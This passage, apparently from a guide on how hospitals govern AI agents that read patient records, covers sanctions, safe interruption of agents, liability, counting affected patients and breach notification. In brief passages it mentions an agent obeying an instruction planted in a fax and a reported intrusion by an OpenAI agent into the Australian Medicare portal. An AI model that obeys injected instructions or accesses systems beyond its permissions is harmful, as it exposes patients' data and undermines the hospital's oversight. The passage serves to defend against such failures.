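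These penalties are uncertain and slow. HHS opened its Yakima investigation in 2018 and announced the settlement five years later, and BayCare signed its agreement more than six years after the complaint. An email from the hospital the same night is likely to do more to stop an employee's snooping.

### What patients can find out

A patient may recognize a name in her log that would mean nothing to a reviewer, such as that of her former husband's new partner. HagaZiekenhuis let patients ask to see their logs and checked the accesses when they did. In the United States, HIPAA gives patients a narrower right to a list of certain disclosures to outsiders over the past six years. The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and routine operations, and doesn't cover employees who look at records inside the hospital. Some hospitals provide fuller logs voluntarily.

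Even a full log helps only a patient who thinks to ask for it. She will find dozens of unfamiliar names, most of them people who had good reason to open her record. An AI agent would make the list harder to read, because drafting one discharge summary adds about 27 entries. The hospital could instead show her a single line, such as "AI agent drafted your discharge summary for Dr. Lee, November 12," and list underneath it the notes the agent read. The hospital should list any access outside that task separately, so the summary line doesn't hide it.

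### Which parts of deterrence apply to an agent

Deterrence depends on the user caring about punishment, but an AI agent has no job or license to lose. It may produce an apology when someone points out an improper access, but the apology is not evidence that it will act differently next time.

A warning must also last. The employees in the trial could remember the email for months, but the discharge-summary agent starts each draft in a new process. If 20 wards use it to produce 120 drafts a day, a warning typed into one session affects only one draft. To make a lasting change, someone has to edit the agent's standing instructions, permissions or software, or replace the model.

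Such a change can reach all 20 wards within minutes, as Duke's instruction about doses reached every Scout user. The hospital should then check the configuration number in each ward's log, because a copy that missed the update will still have the fault.

Deterrence still works on the people who use and supply the agent. A doctor who requests a summary of a patient's record out of curiosity can lose her job, and a supplier that hides a fault can lose its customers. An employee warned about her own access might ask an agent to look at records instead, so the warning email should say that the hospital treats requests through an agent as the employee's own.

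### Replacing staff sanctions

Each common sanction for staff has a rough counterpart for agents:

| Sanction for an employee | Counterpart for an agent | When to use it | What it may not solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Revoke the credential | Misuse may still be going on, or someone may have stolen the key | The cause of the misuse |
| Restricted duties | Narrow the scope | The agent used access that its task doesn't need | Misuse of the access that remains |
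| Warning or retraining | Change the configuration | The fault lies in the instructions, tools or settings | The model may not follow a new instruction |
| Dismissal | Withdraw the model | The behavior returns after other fixes | The replacement may have the same weakness |

A hospital will often need more than one of these responses. If an agent followed an instruction planted in a fax, the hospital would revoke the agent's credential at once, work out which permission allowed the harm, and remove that permission before restarting the agent.

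The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to find and fix the root cause before they return an AI system to use, and to retest the model on its original benchmarks and on data resembling the period of the incident. For the discharge-summary agent, the hospital could replay the incident 300 times in a copy of the EHR. Even if the behavior never recurred, its true rate in that situation could still be as high as 1%, so the hospital should also keep the narrower permissions.

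### Stopping an agent in mid-task

Revoking an agent's credential can be dangerous because it may stop the agent partway through a task. Suppose a doctor has approved switching a patient from heparin, which prevents blood clots, to a tablet that does the same, and an agent is making the change. If the hospital stops the agent after it has canceled the heparin but before it has ordered the tablet, the patient has no protection against clots. If the agent orders the tablet first and is stopped before it cancels the heparin, the patient might get both drugs and bleed.

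The Council's guide treats this as a separate problem from taking a system offline. A hospital must be able to interrupt a sequence of actions partway through, hold the remaining actions for a person to review, and preserve the agent's state as evidence. It must test the procedure at least once a year and make sure that stopping the agent doesn't harm a patient. One way to meet these requirements is as follows:

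1. The EHR refuses all new tool calls from the agent and from any other agent acting on its behalf.
2. It completes or reverses linked changes as a unit. The agent has to submit such changes together, so that the EHR never applies only the first.
3. It moves any other pending actions to a queue that the agent can't reach.
4. It alerts the responsible clinician and lists what the agent changed, what it didn't, and what needs a decision now.
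5. The software saves the agent's instructions, working text and version numbers before anyone restarts or edits it.
6. Staff take over the task by hand.

Steps 5 and 6 can switch order if a patient needs immediate attention. Step 5 requires the software to keep the agent's working files, which it normally deletes after each draft, because they may be the only evidence of what misled the model.

The discharge-summary agent is much easier to stop because it changes only an unsigned draft. The EHR should mark the half-finished draft as incomplete and prevent the doctor from signing it by mistake.

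The Council requires more than one authorized person to approve disabling an AI system when doing so would have serious consequences. This protects patients from a hasty or malicious shutdown, but it could cause delays in an emergency. A hospital could let any treating clinician halt the drug agent for her own patient, and require two people to turn it off everywhere.

Staff also have to be able to do the work without the agent. If a summary takes a doctor 20 minutes, the 20 wards would suddenly need 40 hours of doctors' time a day. The Council warns that people may lose the skill to do a task by hand after relying on AI for a long time. It requires a written fallback procedure, annual tests and training for the staff who would use it.

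### Who answers for the access

Several parties may have contributed to an improper access: the doctor who made the request, the hospital that set the permissions, the supplier that built the agent and the developer that trained the model. The log helps to distinguish what each one did. The Dutch logging standard that HagaZiekenhuis had to follow requires hospitals to record both the user and the responsible user on whose behalf that user acted. That requirement suits an agent with a delegated identity, but the name in the log doesn't establish who was at fault.

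| What went wrong | Who is mainly at fault | Who else may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor requested a colleague's summary out of curiosity | The doctor | The hospital, if it didn't review such requests |
| The hospital let the agent open records on every ward | The hospital | The supplier, if it recommended that setting |
| An update to the agent's software returned the wrong patient's notes | The supplier | The hospital, if it installed the update without testing it |
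| The model obeyed a planted instruction | Whoever planted it | The developer, supplier and hospital, depending on what each had promised and which safeguards were missing |

The doctor is responsible for having a good reason to ask and for what she signs, but she should not have to answer for every tool call the agent makes under her name. If the agent put another patient's diagnosis in the draft and she signed it without reading it, she shares the blame for the disclosure.

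The hospital should answer to the patient in every case. It chose the agent, set its permissions and holds the log, and a patient can't be expected to work out which company's software failed. *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (Oostveen and Rijsenbrij, 2023) discusses a Dutch ruling that held Bravis hospital liable for damage from an employee's unlawful access to a patient's record. If a hospital is liable even when an employee breaks its rules, it will find it hard to avoid liability by blaming an agent it installed.

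A hospital may be unable to inspect or fix the model, and suppliers would have little reason to be careful if the hospital had to bear the whole cost of any harm. The Council recommends that contracts make suppliers cover losses from their own failures, such as falling short of their published performance. If the developer has a contract only with the supplier, the hospital would have to claim through the supplier. Open-source models usually come with no warranty. The hospital should also ask its insurers whether their policies exclude harm involving AI.

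Suppliers can also face regulators directly. Armon and Abrams, in *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*, describe a March 2026 settlement in which MMG Fusion, a software company that handled patients' data for healthcare providers, admitted no wrongdoing.

### Counting the affected patients

After stopping the misuse, the hospital has to find out whom it affected. Suppose the supplier updates the discharge-summary agent's notes tool on October 1, and the new version sometimes returns notes from a patient with a similar number. A reviewer notices on November 12. The hospital could work through the log in this order:

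1. It uses the version numbers to find every draft made with the faulty tool. At six a day for 42 days, there are 252.
2. It compares the patient on each returned note with the patient named in the task. In this example, 31 notes in 19 drafts belong to someone else.
3. It counts people instead of log entries. The 31 notes came from 17 patients.
4. It checks where the information went, including signed summaries, other agents and outside companies.

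Because of the fault, the 17 patients lost some privacy, and the 19 whose drafts drew on someone else's notes may now have errors in their records. If two people belong to both groups, the hospital has 34 people to contact (17 + 19 − 2).

The hospital can make this count only if it logged the data that the tool returned. Without that log, it would have to check all 252 drafts by hand and might never identify the 17 patients whose notes ended up in the wrong place.

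The 19 possible errors are more urgent than any legal deadline because a patient's next doctor may already be prescribing based on another person's kidney disease. The hospital should call the patient the same day and correct the summary.

### Telling patients and regulators

HIPAA requires a hospital to notify patients of a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the hospital must also tell HHS within the same period. Under European law, a hospital normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. The notice to patients should explain in plain language what the agent opened, where the information went and what they can do.

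If a supplier discovers a breach first, HIPAA gives it up to 60 days to tell the hospital, which may then have another 60 days to tell patients. A patient could therefore wait four months even if both meet their deadlines. To shorten this delay, the Council recommends contracts that require suppliers to report breaches of customers' data within 72 hours.

Authorities sometimes learn of incidents after longer delays. HHS learned of MMG Fusion's December 2020 incident through a complaint in January 2023. HHS says the incident affected 15 million people. Robinson reports that OpenAI's agent intruded into the Australian Medicare portal in June, and that OpenAI identified the intrusion in August but didn't inform the authorities until September.

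Delay can make a breach larger and harder to repair. At the rate in the example, the faulty tool would spoil about 14 more drafts on one ward in another 30 days, or about 270 across 20 wards. Meanwhile, other doctors can copy the errors into their own records, and people who received a misdirected summary can change jobs before anyone asks them to delete it. In the Ontario case, two of the seven patients had died by the time the hospital sent its notices.

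A hospital can test how quickly it would respond by running a drill once a year. It can pick an old version of the agent at random, pretend that version was faulty, and time how long staff take to list the patients whose records that version opened.
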